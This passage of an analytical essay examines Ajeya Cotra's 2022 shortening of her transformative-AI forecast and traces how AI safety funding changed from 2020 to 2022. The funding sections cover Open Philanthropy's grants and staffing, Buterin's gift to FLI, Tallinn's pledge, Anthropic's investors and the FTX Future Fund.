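Cotra's second change was to the effective horizon length, or how long a model works before it gets feedback in training. Her 2020 estimate had a median of several hours, mainly because she thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. She expected developers to teach this by having a model learn many complex skills from scratch, such as playing a difficult video game or doing a new kind of mathematics. Each attempt to learn a skill would be one training example and might take as long as a person needs to learn it.

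Cotra had come to doubt that the first transformative models would need this kind of training, though she had seen little evidence since 2020 that it would be cheaper than she had thought. An AI that had studied far more code than any person could read might do AI research with the skills it already had, as experienced engineers often do. Models that learned more efficiently could come later, after AI had sped up the research.

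Cotra rejected GPT-3's in-context learning as evidence on this point, for a reason similar to nostalgebraist's. She added that a bilingual person shown two translated sentences would immediately understand that they were being asked to translate, so the examples teach nothing that takes a person long to learn. She had not seen a language model learn, over a long exchange, a skill it definitely lacked at the start.

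She also rejected EfficientZero, a system that learned Atari games from about two hours of play per game. It used that time to learn facts such as which way a paddle moves and what happens when an enemy hits the player, then searched for good moves. Cotra thought a person would work out those facts in 15 to 60 seconds. A commenter found the comparison unfair because an adult has spent years watching objects move and collide. But the objection also supports her claim that existing systems lacked something people could draw on when learning a new task.

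Cotra said it would persuade her if, for example, a model trained on several video games could then learn to play a new one decently within a few hours. Another example was a language model that performed well after reading only as many words as a person encounters in a lifetime.

Cotra added a new anchor, which she called GPT-N, because she now took short tasks more seriously. Her short-horizon anchor had covered horizons from one second to 1,000 seconds, with a midpoint of 32 seconds, while a language model's horizon is only about one second. She now put significant weight on the possibility that training a transformative model would take about as much compute as training a language model roughly the size of a brain. Developers would probably train the model further by trial and error, but she expected that further training to need far less data.

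Dividing the short-horizon median of 10^31 FLOP by 32 gives about 3 × 10^29. With the other inputs from Cotra's 2020 model, developers could afford that much compute in about 2031, the short-horizon median in about 2035, and the medium-horizon median in 2044. Moving weight from the medium-horizon anchor to GPT-N can therefore shorten a forecast by more than a decade, even without new discoveries about AI.

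Cotra said she had thought of this possibility in 2020 but found it less salient then. GPT-3 may have made it more salient, since successful language models make it easier to imagine a larger one leading to transformative AI. Cotra herself said she took short horizons more seriously because of the lower bar for transformative AI.

### Feedback between money and research

Cotra admitted that she had not thought very hard about her 2020 projections for hardware, algorithms and spending. She now wanted to model the rate of progress as depending on how much developers invested in research. If early systems made money, companies would spend more on better chips and algorithms. Those systems might also do part of the research alongside people. Both effects would make transformative AI affordable sooner.

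She credited Carl Shulman with raising this point and Tom Davidson, who later built it into his own model, with developing it. She also thanked Shulman and Paul Christiano for discussions about the lower bar, and Shulman and Daniel Kokotajlo for discussions about shorter training tasks. Her most important reasons therefore came largely from conversations with people working on the same question. This makes her revision weak independent confirmation of Kokotajlo's forecast, though the arguments may still be right.

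### What AI systems contributed

Two of Cotra's reasons for the revision rested mainly on how AI had performed since 2020, and she ranked both below her changes to the argument. One was that models had continued to improve with size. Two years without a clear failure raised her confidence only modestly, because in her 2020 model she had already assigned an 80% chance that existing methods would produce transformative AI if developers scaled them up by a large but not astronomical amount.

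This evidence could have had only a small effect within her model. Even if it had raised the 80% to 100%, and she had increased the probability of every arrival date in proportion, the chance of transformative AI by 2036 would have risen from 15% to about 19%, well short of her revised estimate of 35%.

Faster progress on benchmarks may have been more important. Cotra's comparison with brains had told her little about what AI would be able to do in the next few years. She likened predicting this to guessing how well mice could write code if breeders had selected them for programming for thousands of years. She had not closely followed progress on individual abilities and would have relied on specialist forecasters. Scores on some tests then rose much faster than those forecasters expected. She counted this as a reason for a shorter timeline, but she didn't know how much weight to give it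 and thought she might be giving it too little.

Lifland had revised his forecast because of the same contest. Cotra had based hers on compute requirements, so she had no obvious number to change in response to a surprising score.

### A tenfold correction to the price of computation

Cotra had assumed that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020. She now thought the true figure was about 9.4 times higher. Her original estimate used a chip that was about to be replaced by a better one, rental prices above what large companies paid, and a lower utilization rate than developers were achieving by 2022. She estimated that these errors had made computation look too expensive by factors of 2.5, 2.5 and 1.5.

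The correction, a factor of 9.4, is about 3.2 doublings, or about eight years of hardware progress at her assumed rate of one doubling every two and a half years. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* analysed 470 models of graphics processor and found a similar doubling time of 2.46 years. According to Epoch AI, earlier estimates of the time for a tenfold improvement ranged from about 6 to 15 years.

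The correction brings the median forward by less than eight years, because her model also included rising spending and better algorithms. As long as spending doubles every two years, the three trends together double effective compute 1.3 times a year, so 3.2 doublings take only two and a half years. Once spending reaches its ceiling, they take nearly four years. The correction moves the date for the medium-horizon anchor from 2044 to 2041.

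Apart from the feedback effects, Cotra did not change the rate of algorithmic progress, which Astral Codex Ten later identified as her main error. A commenter on the 2022 post had asked about it, noting that newer data suggested algorithmic efficiency was doubling every year. Using the faster rate from 2020 onward would have moved the medium-horizon date by eight years, to about 2036, compared with three years from correcting the price of computation.

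By 2026, most forecasters expected a date closer to Cotra's new median of 2040 than to her old one of 2050, but she had not found the largest error in her model. Readers who judge the revision only by its direction may give her reasons too much credit.

### Reasons for a longer timeline

Cotra thought the arguments for a longer timeline were much weaker overall, but two of them offset part of the ten-year reduction. One was that Chinchilla implied a brain-sized model would need more training data. The resulting ninefold increase in compute almost exactly cancels the correction to the price of computation.

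Commenters found it strange that a discovery about training models more efficiently should delay transformative AI. One argued that Chinchilla also weakens Cotra's assumption that a transformative model must be about as large as a brain. A person can't live long enough to read the whole internet, so the brain may be larger than it would need to be if it could learn from more data. Developers could then match it with a smaller model trained on much more text. If that is right, the ninefold increase is too large.

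Her other reason was that companies had made little money from language models. She had expected more products with lasting value and wondered whether the models were less impressive than they seemed, or harder to turn into useful tools. Asked for examples of such products, she mentioned assistants that could write emails or do simple shopping, and coding tools that people liked more than OpenAI's Codex. A commenter suggested that large companies were holding back for fear of harm and bad publicity. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than four months later, and its success greatly weakened Cotra's argument.

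Cotra still expected transformative AI to be expensive. She gave about a 15% chance that training it would cost less than $10 billion, and a similar chance that its developer would be worth less than 2% as much as the largest technology companies. She thought a small laboratory was much more likely to grow into a very valuable company before developing transformative AI.

### The biases she named

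Cotra wrote that much of the variation in people's stated timelines came from "messy psychological stuff", and described pressures to move her own forecast both earlier and later.

Cotra suspected that she had an incentive to revise her forecast slowly and keep some hope that her original view would turn out to be right, because a large revision might make people think the earlier forecast had been unreasonable. If so, her published median may have lagged behind what the evidence justified.

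But most of her friends and colleagues expected transformative AI soon, and for many of them, that belief helped justify having devoted their careers to AI risk. Her own career choices since 2020 also looked better under the new forecast. In two years she had constantly heard that her timelines were too long and hardly ever that they were too short, although she thought most economists, machine learning researchers and members of the public would have said the opposite. [Her critics wanted an earlier date, while almost everyone else would have wanted a later one.]

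Cotra thought she was less curious than she should have been about arguments for a later date. She spent most of her time imagining worlds in which AI progressed quickly. Slow progress was harder to picture, because more of the world would have changed by the time transformative AI arrived, and it was less relevant to what she should do now. She wasn't sure whether her new median matched the typical view among the people she spent time with or was still later.

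The post doesn't show which pressure was stronger. The social explanation fits the order of Cotra's reasons well, since the most important ones came from discussion rather than measurements. But people can also find good arguments by talking to colleagues, and the case for automating AI research first has to be judged on whether it is true.

### What she said about money

Cotra wrote that a shorter timeline meant, in theory, that Open Philanthropy should give more to AI risk relative to its other causes, such as preventing engineered pandemics. She didn't expect the revision to change the budget in practice. Open Philanthropy had already wanted to spend more on AI risk under her earlier forecast, but was held back more by a "lack of capacity for seeking out and evaluating possible grants" than by a shortage of money.

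This is unusually direct evidence about whether the forecast affected spending. Cotra worked for Open Philanthropy, wrote at the time of the revision, and had no obvious reason to play down its importance. Her explanation is consistent with Karnofsky's complaint in 2016 that Open Philanthropy had too few staff for the money available. However, it applies only to Open Philanthropy, and she was describing the general situation rather than explaining any particular grant.

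She was also unsure how much moving her median from 2050 to 2040 mattered for her own decisions. The work she had chosen since 2020 looked about as good or better on the shorter timeline. She expected the change mainly to make her speak more forcefully about urgency, for example when recruiting people to work on AI safety or policy. She was also thinking more about whether fairly limited AI systems could do a great deal of safety research in the last months before much more dangerous ones arrived.

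The forecast could affect spending indirectly through recruitment. If a greater sense of urgency brought in more people who could find and assess grants, or more researchers worth funding, Open Philanthropy could spend more of the money it already had. Hiring and training them would take time, so any resulting increase in grants would probably have come after 2022.

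## Open Philanthropy's AI grants year by year

Open Philanthropy had awarded about two thirds of its 2022 AI safety funding by the time Cotra published her shorter timeline that August. The dates and amounts come from its public grants database. Comparisons between years can be misleading because a few very large awards can make one year's total much higher than the next.

### Totals by year of award

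The database lists AI safety grants under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". The table gives totals for that category, first for all grants and then excluding known grants over $10 million.

| Year of award | All AI grants | Without the largest | Grants left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2020, yearly average | at most $26 million | at most $11 million | OpenAI ($30 million, 2017); Center for Security and Emerging Technology ($55 million, 2019) |
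| 2021 | $64.1 million | at most $53 million | Center for Human-Compatible AI ($11 million) |
| 2022 | $72.3 million | $33.8 million | Deep learning projects ($14.5 million); MIT ($13.3 million); Redwood Research ($10.7 million) |
| 2023 | about $46 million | – | – |

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a policy research centre at Georgetown University, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a research group at Berkeley.

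The averages for 2015 to 2020 are derived from a trend line in Vasco Grilo's *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* (2022). Grilo fitted a straight line to the yearly totals from 2015 to 2021, in 2020 dollars, and extended it to predict $105 million for 2025, or about $96 million without his allowance for inflation. The line rises by $9.34 million a year, which puts it at $31 million in 2018, the middle year of his data. A fitted line passes through the average at the middle year, so the seven years totaled about $216 million. Subtracting the table's 2021 total leaves about $155 million for the first six years, of which the OpenAI and CSET grants account for $87 million in 2020 dollars. The $155 million and the averages based on it are upper limits, because Grilo collected his 2021 total later and it may have been higher than the table's.

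In Metaculus' *How much will Open Philanthropy grant in their focus area* (2021), 27 people predicted the year's total. Their median was $50.3 million, with a 50% chance of a total between $30.5 million and $95.6 million and a 23% chance of more than $100 million. The question resolved at $64.1 million, which was 28% above the median but well inside the 50% range.

The 2022 figure is the sum of the 47 AI grants that the database dates to that year. The 2023 figure comes from McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, which also counts about $336 million in AI safety grants altogether, almost the same as the sum of the table's totals.

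22tom (2024), in *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, also found that grants fell after 2022, from $62.1 million that year to $43.4 million in 2023. This count covers only technical work and excludes tests of what AI models can do. If both counts for 2023 were complete, less than $3 million would have gone to all work on AI policy and model testing, which is implausibly little, so it is less certain how much grants fell than that they did.

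Even excluding the largest awards, Open Philanthropy gave about three times as much in 2022 as in an average year before 2021. This exaggerates the growth somewhat, since the earlier average includes 2015 and 2016, when the programme was just starting.

### What award dates hide

Open Philanthropy often commits several years of money at once, and the database lists the whole sum under the award date. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) describes the $30 million grant as $10 million a year for three years. The CSET and CHAI grants each covered five years. The next table shows the effect, in millions of dollars, of spreading these three grants evenly over the years they covered.

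| Year | Entered at award | Spread over the grant |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 30 | 10 |
| 2018 | 0 | 10 |
| 2019 | 55 | 21 |
| 2020 | 0 | 11 |
| 2021 | 11 | 13.2 |
| 2022 | 0 | 13.2 |
| 2023 | 0 | 13.2 |

The recipients of these three grants would have seen a rise of only about $2 million from 2020 to 2021. Counted by award date, the money falls to zero in 2020 and returns in 2021, which looks like a response to GPT-3. Estimates of a single year's spending can also differ widely depending on how grants are dated. According to McAleese, the careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that effective altruists (people trying to do as much good as possible with their money and careers) spent about $40 million on AI safety worldwide in 2019. That is less than the CSET grant alone, so the charity can't have counted the whole grant in 2019.

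The date of an award may also differ from the date of the decision. Karnofsky and Berger's *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022* lists a major grant to MIT for research on trends in AI and computing among 2021's achievements. The database dates a $13.3 million grant to MIT on the same subject to March 2022. If these are the same grant, moving it to 2021 would turn a rise from $64 million in 2021 to $72 million in 2022 into a fall from $77 million to $59 million. The series is so short and uneven that whether funding appears to have grown in the year of Cotra's revision can depend on a single grant.

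Open Philanthropy also takes time to publish its grants, so when Metaculus settled its question on 28 February 2022, it could count only those published by then. The gap between grants made and grants published is larger for more recent years. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) updates an earlier tally of grants by funders linked to effective altruism. After a reader pointed out that the database might be missing as much as half of Open Philanthropy's 2025 spending on catastrophic risks, the update raised its figures for Open Philanthropy to allow for grants that had not yet been published or never would be.

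The category labels can be even more misleading. In the comments on the original *Historical EA funding data* (2022), one reader calculated that Open Philanthropy had given just $1.8 million to AI in the first eight months of 2022, about a tenth of what FTX's new fund had given. The dataset's compiler explained that a grant can carry two labels, "Longtermism" and "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", but the downloadable file keeps only one. The file therefore omitted the AI label from the MIT grant, which alone was worth seven times the reader's total. Grilo had the same problem when he found only three grants labelled as AI in the file, and he had to use the labels on the website, which gave him 107.

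Open Philanthropy's AI risk category covers only part of its funding that helped AI safety. In 2022 it awarded about another $72 million under "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)". That money paid for scholarships, student groups and offices, many of which had little to do with AI, but it also included $2 million for BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, and $4.5 million for Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong. A grant meant to get more people working on AI risk might have been filed under either category.

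### A weak trend

Grilo's trend line for Open Philanthropy's yearly AI grant totals rises by $9.34 million a year, but the totals are scattered widely around it. The trend explains 42% of their variation. Judging by his standard error, a typical total was about $26 million from the line, almost as much as the average yearly total. The slope's 95% confidence interval runs from −$3 million to $22 million a year.

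The p-value was 0.114, meaning that if there were no trend, chance would produce a slope at least this steep, up or down, about 11% of the time. Grilo took this to mean 90% confidence that grants had grown, but a p-value doesn't measure the probability that a trend is real. The calculation also assumes that each year's total varies independently around the line, which is doubtful when one award covers several years of a recipient's budget.

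His result is compatible with both steady growth planned long before GPT-3 and a jump in 2021 with no trend before it. Only one full year in his data came after GPT-3, so the line can't distinguish between them.

The Open Phil AI Fellowship, which supported a new class of machine learning graduate students each year, allows a small comparison that doesn't depend on occasional large awards. The 2019 and 2020 classes each received about $2.3 million, the 2021 class $1 million and the 2022 class $1.84 million. If Open Philanthropy wanted to spend more on AI safety because of GPT-3, it didn't do so through this programme. It may have thought other uses of the money had become more urgent, since graduate students take years to train.

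### New recipients in 2021 and 2022

Much of the growth went to organisations and programmes that had barely existed a few years earlier. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), received one of the major grants of 2021 and another in 2022. Open Philanthropy also invited researchers to propose alignment projects that used deep learning, the neural network methods behind GPT-3. The successful proposals appear in the database as a single entry of $14.5 million, the largest AI award of 2022.

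Other recipients included Epoch AI and the Center for AI Safety, which does technical research and helps people enter the field. SERI MATS, which pairs aspiring alignment researchers with experienced mentors, received money through several organisations that handled its finances or ran part of the programme.

| Award | Date | Amount | Cotra's August 2022 post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects using deep learning | April 2022 | $14.5 million | Before |
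| SERI MATS | April 2022 | $1.0 million | Before |
| Epoch AI | June 2022 | $1.96 million | Before |
| Redwood Research | August 2022 | $10.7 million | Same month |
| SERI MATS in London | October 2022 | $0.46 million | After |
| Center for AI Safety | November 2022 | $5.16 million | After |
| SERI MATS, two grants | November 2022 | $3.6 million | After |

Open Philanthropy awarded $47.7 million from January to July 2022, an average of $6.8 million a month. From August to December it awarded $24.6 million, or $4.9 million a month. The later total is lower even though it includes the Redwood grant, which staff had almost certainly begun to assess before Cotra's post appeared. If her revision increased the budget, the increase did not come in those five months. However, FTX's collapse in November complicates any comparison with the end of the year.

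Some recipients did get more after August. SERI MATS received about four times as much from October to December as it had in April. The Alignment Research Center, Paul Christiano's research organisation, received $265,000 in March and $1.25 million in November. These increases could reflect greater urgency, but young organisations also tend to ask for more once they have shown that they can use the money. The earlier grants show that Open Philanthropy already considered both worth funding.

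The dates are weaker evidence about beliefs that staff hadn't yet published. Cotra's views had been changing gradually since 2020, and colleagues could have known about them long before August, so an award in April 2022 could reflect a shorter timeline. The deep learning programme does show that staff thought research on existing methods was worthwhile. But Karnofsky had made a similar argument in 2016, so the programme needn't mean that his forecast had changed.

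Open Philanthropy continued to fund the new organisations after 2022, but not always for long. It gave Epoch a further $6.9 million for general support in 2023, according to its page *Epoch — General Support (2022)*. That year it also gave the Center for AI Safety another $4 million for general support and then, in October, an "exit grant" of $1.9 million, according to its page *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)*. Open Philanthropy often makes an exit grant when it decides to stop supporting an organisation.

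### The plan to double and then triple grants

In May 2022, three months before Cotra's post, Karnofsky and Berger announced that Open Philanthropy aimed to roughly double its total recommendations that year and triple them by 2025. It had recommended over $400 million in 2021, so the plan implied about $800 million in 2022 and $1.2 billion in 2025. Charles Dillon's *Predicting Open Phil Grants* (2021) gives lower totals for the previous two years, $298 million for 2019 and $271 million for 2020.

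The plan covered every cause, including farm animal welfare, scientific research and global health, which received most of the money in 2021. Karnofsky and Berger set no target for AI and didn't mention shorter timelines as a reason to expand, although their review listed the reports on AI risk that staff had published that year. This is good evidence that Open Philanthropy intended to grow regardless of what Cotra concluded, but it doesn't show how Karnofsky, who oversaw the longtermist grants, would have divided the extra money.

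Open Philanthropy's total giving took longer to grow than planned. *Our progress in 2023 and plans for 2024* reports that annual giving had nearly doubled over two years, to more than $750 million. AI grants rose only about 13% in 2022. If they had doubled with the overall target, they would have reached about $128 million that year. By 2023 they were below their 2021 level, and their share of all grants had fallen from roughly 16% in 2021 to about 6%.

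McAleese later estimated Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding at $63.6 million for 2024, almost the same as in 2021. *How much money will Open Philanthropy grant towards AI risk reduction* (Charles, 2021) collected forecasts for 2025 that implied only modest growth, with a last estimate of $75.5 million. Manifund, a site that helps projects raise money, now lists $409 million for Coefficient Giving in 2025 and expects $1 billion in 2026. Manifund's definition is probably broader, but no plausible difference in definitions would explain such a large gap. The steepest rise in Open Philanthropy's AI funding came several years after GPT-3 and Cotra's revision.

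### Who assessed the grants

Daniel Dewey was Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk for several years. Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* lists him as the investigator of a $1.1 million grant in December 2019 for research led by Jacob Steinhardt. Others handled some AI grants. Longterm Wiki's *Centre for the Governance of AI — General Support (2020)* records that in 2020 a committee that advised on grants to effective altruist organisations assessed a $450,000 grant to the Centre for the Governance of AI, a policy research group.

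Dewey had left by May 2021, and Open Philanthropy seems to have had no full-time grantmaker for technical AI safety from then until November 2022, when Cotra began making grants. The best evidence is Cotra's September 2023 comment on Marius Hobbhahn's *There should be more AI safety orgs*, where she said she was the only person at Open Philanthropy who worked primarily on funding technical research.

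Other staff must therefore have assessed the technical grants of 2021 and 2022. Karnofsky oversaw longtermist grants from June 2021. By 2023 Luke Muehlhauser led AI governance work, and Claire Zabel led a team that helped people enter the field and sometimes funded their training in AI safety. Neither team would normally have handled a large technical grant, such as one for a new research organisation.

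Open Philanthropy awarded far more for AI safety in 2021 and 2022 than in an average earlier year, despite having few specialists. Large grants probably made this possible. Three awards made up 53% of the AI money in 2022, while the median award was about $309,000. Assessing a $10 million grant takes more work than assessing a $300,000 one, but not 30 times more. A small staff can therefore award a lot of money if a few organisations are able to use it, but will struggle to spend the same amount through many small grants.

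According to Cotra's comment, a lack of staff limited spending after she took over. She had no team members in September 2023 and expected one to join in October. She spent her first few months assessing applicants who had lost money when FTX collapsed, most of them academics. After that, she spent much of her time renewing existing grants and considering proposals from advisers. Although the largest award of 2022 had come from an open invitation for applications, she avoided issuing one because she couldn't have kept up with the responses.

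She was also cautious about funding new organisations, particularly those with young or inexperienced founders. Such grants had often led to complications, and senior staff hadn't had time to decide on a general policy, so each proposal needed more individual attention. This made the staff shortage worse.

Karnofsky and Berger had foreseen the problem in their plan for 2022. They wrote that the staff would have to grow along with the grants, and aimed to hire more than 30 people that year and over 100 within four years. They reported 27 full-time hires since their previous review, and by early 2024 the staff had more than doubled, to about 110. Yet in September 2023 Open Philanthropy still had only one grantmaker dedicated to technical AI safety, so it had mostly hired people for other work.

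The staffing limit was therefore partly a choice. Linch, a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, said in the same discussion that he wasn't sure Open Philanthropy was trying very hard to hire technical grantmakers. He pointed out that people who could have done the job well, including Karnofsky, had moved to other projects. He also suggested that Open Philanthropy might be saving money until it had a better strategy, or until just before the most dangerous AI systems arrived. Cotra said hiring was a top priority, and a few weeks later Open Philanthropy was advertising jobs on her team.

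A shortage of good proposals may have mattered too. Favaloro, who later built a second team for technical grants at Open Philanthropy, said that when staff looked for opportunities they had missed, they found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund. Grantmakers can reduce the shortage by encouraging researchers to start projects and helping them plan, but this also takes staff time. In 2023, Cotra was trying to keep some of her time free for it.

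## New funders in 2021 and 2022

While Open Philanthropy was short of people to assess grants, other donors contributed large sums. Much of the money came from cryptocurrency, which rose steeply in price from late 2020 to late 2021. Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, made the largest single gift. Jaan Tallinn, who had supported AI safety for years, gave more than before. The founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX set up a foundation. Tallinn and FTX also invested in Anthropic, a company started by some of the people who had built GPT-3.

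### Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute

In May 2021 Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) a large amount of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency. Bordelon (2024), in *The little-known AI group that got $660 million*, reported that FLI had begun the year with $2.4 million and that its spokesman put the final value of the gift at $665.8 million. That is about twice what Open Philanthropy awarded for AI safety from 2015 to 2023.

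Buterin had not planned to give nearly this much. Malwa (2026) reported his account in *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI*. The coin's creators had sent him a huge holding without asking, so that they could advertise that he owned half the supply. The holding was soon worth more than $1 billion on paper. Buterin expected a crash, so he hurried to sell what he could and gave $50 million to GiveWell. He then divided the rest equally between FLI and CryptoRelief, which paid for medical infrastructure in India.

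Buterin thought FLI could sell its half for only $10 million to $25 million, because the coin had so few buyers. By his account, FLI raised about $500 million. This is well below the spokesman's figure, perhaps because Buterin was recalling the cash raised and the spokesman was valuing the gift. On either figure, FLI received at least 20 times the most Buterin had expected. The size of the gift is therefore very weak evidence of how urgent he thought AI risk was.

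The gift was also not only for AI. The plan FLI had shown Buterin covered AI, biotechnology, nuclear weapons, peace and improving public reasoning. Malwa's report of Buterin's reasons mentions neither GPT-3 nor any date for AGI. Bordelon quotes Buterin's fear that AI could become "the new apex species on the planet", but Buterin wrote that in November 2023, two and a half years after the gift.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) spent the money slowly. In *FLI June 2021 Newsletter*, Gilgallon (2021) announced a grant programme of $25 million over several years, less than 4% of the spokesman's figure. The grants were for reducing existential risk in general, which included making AI safe as well as avoiding nuclear war, engineered pandemics and an arms race in autonomous weapons. The programme included fellowships for young AI safety researchers, but CoinDesk's *Vitalik Buterin Thanks Shiba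 Inu Community as Grant Program Begins* (2022) dates the support for PhD students to July 2022, more than a year after the gift.

According to Bordelon, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) moved the "vast majority" of Buterin's gift to other nonprofits that manage assets and to a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the donor can recommend grants later. That would explain why FLI's own accounts show total assets of only $11.8 million at the end of 2022 and $1.8 million a year later. FLI's *Finances* describes the gift as partly an endowment. FLI spent $17 million in 2024, roughly 3% of the gift, and about half of that spending was on grants to other organisations.

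Counting this gift when FLI received it, rather than when FLI spent it, therefore makes the total for AI safety funding in 2021 much larger. Researchers who applied for grants that year would have received very little of the money.

Buterin said that FLI later turned to political and cultural campaigning, and that it justified the change by saying AGI was approaching quickly. He disliked the new approach, which he thought could lead to bans on open-source AI and to one favoured company dominating the world. If his account is right, a belief that AGI was near changed how FLI used its money, but only after FLI had received it.

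### Tallinn's pledge

Tallinn gave to AI safety groups and had co-founded FLI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, according to Fortune (2020). In 2020, he also made a public commitment for 2020 to 2024 in *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*.

He tied the later commitments to ether, the currency of Ethereum. Each year he would give at least 20,000 times that year's lowest price of one ether. The table combines two of his reports, *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* and *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (2025).

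| Year | Lowest price of ether | Commitment | Grants made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $718.11 | $14.4 million | $22 million |
| 2024 | $2,100.00 | $42 million | $51 million |

Tallinn's grants rose by $29 million between 2021 and 2024, and his commitment rose by $27.6 million. He exceeded the commitment by $7.6 million in 2021 and $9 million in 2024. Almost all the growth therefore matches the rise in the price of ether, and the formula does not depend on progress in AI. He could give more than the formula required, so a shorter timeline could have raised his giving further, but there is little sign of this in either year.

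The totals cover all of Tallinn's grants, including some for causes other than AI safety. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes part of his money, assessors choose among applications using the funders' priorities as a guide, but they may also support other work. The fund expects to distribute $63.64 million from its main 2026 round, nearly three times Tallinn's total giving in 2021.

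Tallinn eventually attributed a change in his giving to the speed of AI progress. Bordelon quotes him on a podcast in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, saying of safety researchers that "their research is not going to be there in time". Like FLI, he was changing what he funded. He expected to keep supporting research but would concentrate on regulation and on educating lawmakers.

### Anthropic

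Anthropic is the most direct link between GPT-3 and new funding. Dario Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded the company in 2021 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues. Those colleagues included Tom Brown and Benjamin Mann, the first two names on the GPT-3 paper, and Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, the first two on the scaling laws paper.

In a 2023 interview with Fortune, Dario Amodei said that after GPT-2 and GPT-3, the group that founded Anthropic believed more strongly than most of their colleagues that models would keep improving almost without limit as developers added compute, and that scaling alone would not make them safe. Amodei was describing his own motives two years later, but his account fits what the group had published in 2020.

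Anthropic announced two rounds of investment in this period:

| Announced | Amount | Lead investor | Other investors included |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | $124 million | Jaan Tallinn | Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt |
| April 2022 | $580 million | Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX | Jaan Tallinn, Caroline Ellison, Nishad Singh |

The company said it would spend the money on research to make large models reliable and steerable, and on the computing infrastructure this required. Neither announcement gave a date for AGI.

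The two rounds came to $704 million, about five times what Open Philanthropy awarded for AI safety in 2021 and 2022. Adding the investments to the grants would be a mistake, because investors, unlike donors, receive shares they can sell, perhaps at a large profit. Someone who cared only about returns might have made the same investment, so it is weaker evidence of concern about safety than a grant.

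The investment in Anthropic also pays for building powerful models, which the company needs in order to have a product. Anthropic argues that researchers need such models to study the dangers properly. Critics reply that another well-funded developer speeds up the race to build them. Someone who accepts that criticism would subtract some of the investment from total safety funding.

GPT-3 could attract money from safety donors without changing their grants. Moskovitz and Tallinn could both back the people who had built GPT-3 by buying shares, and grant databases don't include that money. It is less clear whether GPT-3 persuaded them that AI was more urgent or only that this team was worth backing.

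### The Future Fund's first grants

In February 2022 the FTX Foundation launched the Future Fund to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, ran it. The Future Fund (2022) planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and thought it could in principle distribute up to $1 billion. Most of the money came from Bankman-Fried, with major contributions from three colleagues, Ellison, Singh and Gary Wang. At the time, investors valued FTX at $32 billion.

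The launch announcement gave no timeline for AI. It attributed the money to Bankman-Fried's decision at age 20 to earn as much as he could and give it away. He turned 20 in 2012, eight years before GPT-3. AI was one of several areas of interest, alongside pandemic prevention, economic growth and better institutions. Beckstead's team told a reader that the areas were in no particular order and that its members disagreed about which mattered most.

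By mid-June 2022, the Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million (Future Fund, 2022). AI received $20 million of this, less than pandemics and other catastrophes ($30 million) or effective altruism ($34 million). Much of the AI money came through "regranting", in which the fund gave more than 100 outside people budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars and usually approved the grants they chose within three days.

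| Who chose the grants | Total | For AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | $31 million | $11 million | 35% |
| Staff, from an open call for applications | $27 million | $5 million | 19% |
| Staff, from their own search | $73 million | about $4 million | about 5% |
| All | $132 million | $20 million | 15% |

The third row is the total minus the first two rows, so rounding could change it by about a million dollars. The same subtraction leaves only one AI grant from the staff's own search. The outsiders had put more than a third of their money into AI, and nearly half of that AI money went to Ought in a single $5 million grant. Ought was building a research assistant from language models. Some AI funding may be counted under other categories. For example, the staff gave Longview Philanthropy $15 million to regrant to longtermist causes.

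The Future Fund was giving about $5 million a month to AI, not far below Open Philanthropy's $6.8 million a month between January and July. It had reached this rate in under four months with a very small staff. Regranting eased the shortage of grantmakers that held back Open Philanthropy, because people outside the fund did most of the searching for grantees. The staff estimated that regrants took less than half as much of their time per dollar as the open call, which had drawn more than 1,700 applications, 69 of which they funded. But more than half of the regrantors had not yet made a grant.

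One regrant of up to $250,000 supported the 2022 repeat of Katja Grace's survey of AI researchers, so in this case the funding came before the survey's forecasts.

### What Beckstead believed about AGI

In September 2022 Beckstead announced the AI Worldview Prize, which offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that changed the fund's assumptions about AI. This required him to state those assumptions as probabilities. He gave his own, which he described as fair betting odds, and noted that his colleagues and donors did not necessarily share them.

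| Claim | His probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% | – |
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control of it causes extinction or drastically limits humanity's future | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |

Beckstead also said that the probability per year was highest in 2022 and fell steadily to about half that level by 2100, with the remaining 40% assigned to later dates or never. If the yearly probability falls in a straight line, it starts at just over 1%. This gives 20% by 2043, matching his stated figure, about 14% by the end of 2036, and a median of about 2083.

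The next table compares these figures with both of Cotra's forecasts for transformative AI. Where she gave no year for a 20% probability, the year shown is a linear interpolation between the nearest years she gave.

| Probability of arrival | Beckstead, September 2022 | Cotra, 2020 | Cotra, August 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2043 | about 2038 | about 2032 |
| 50% | about 2083 | about 2050 | about 2040 |
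| 60% | 2100 | about 2064 | about 2050 |

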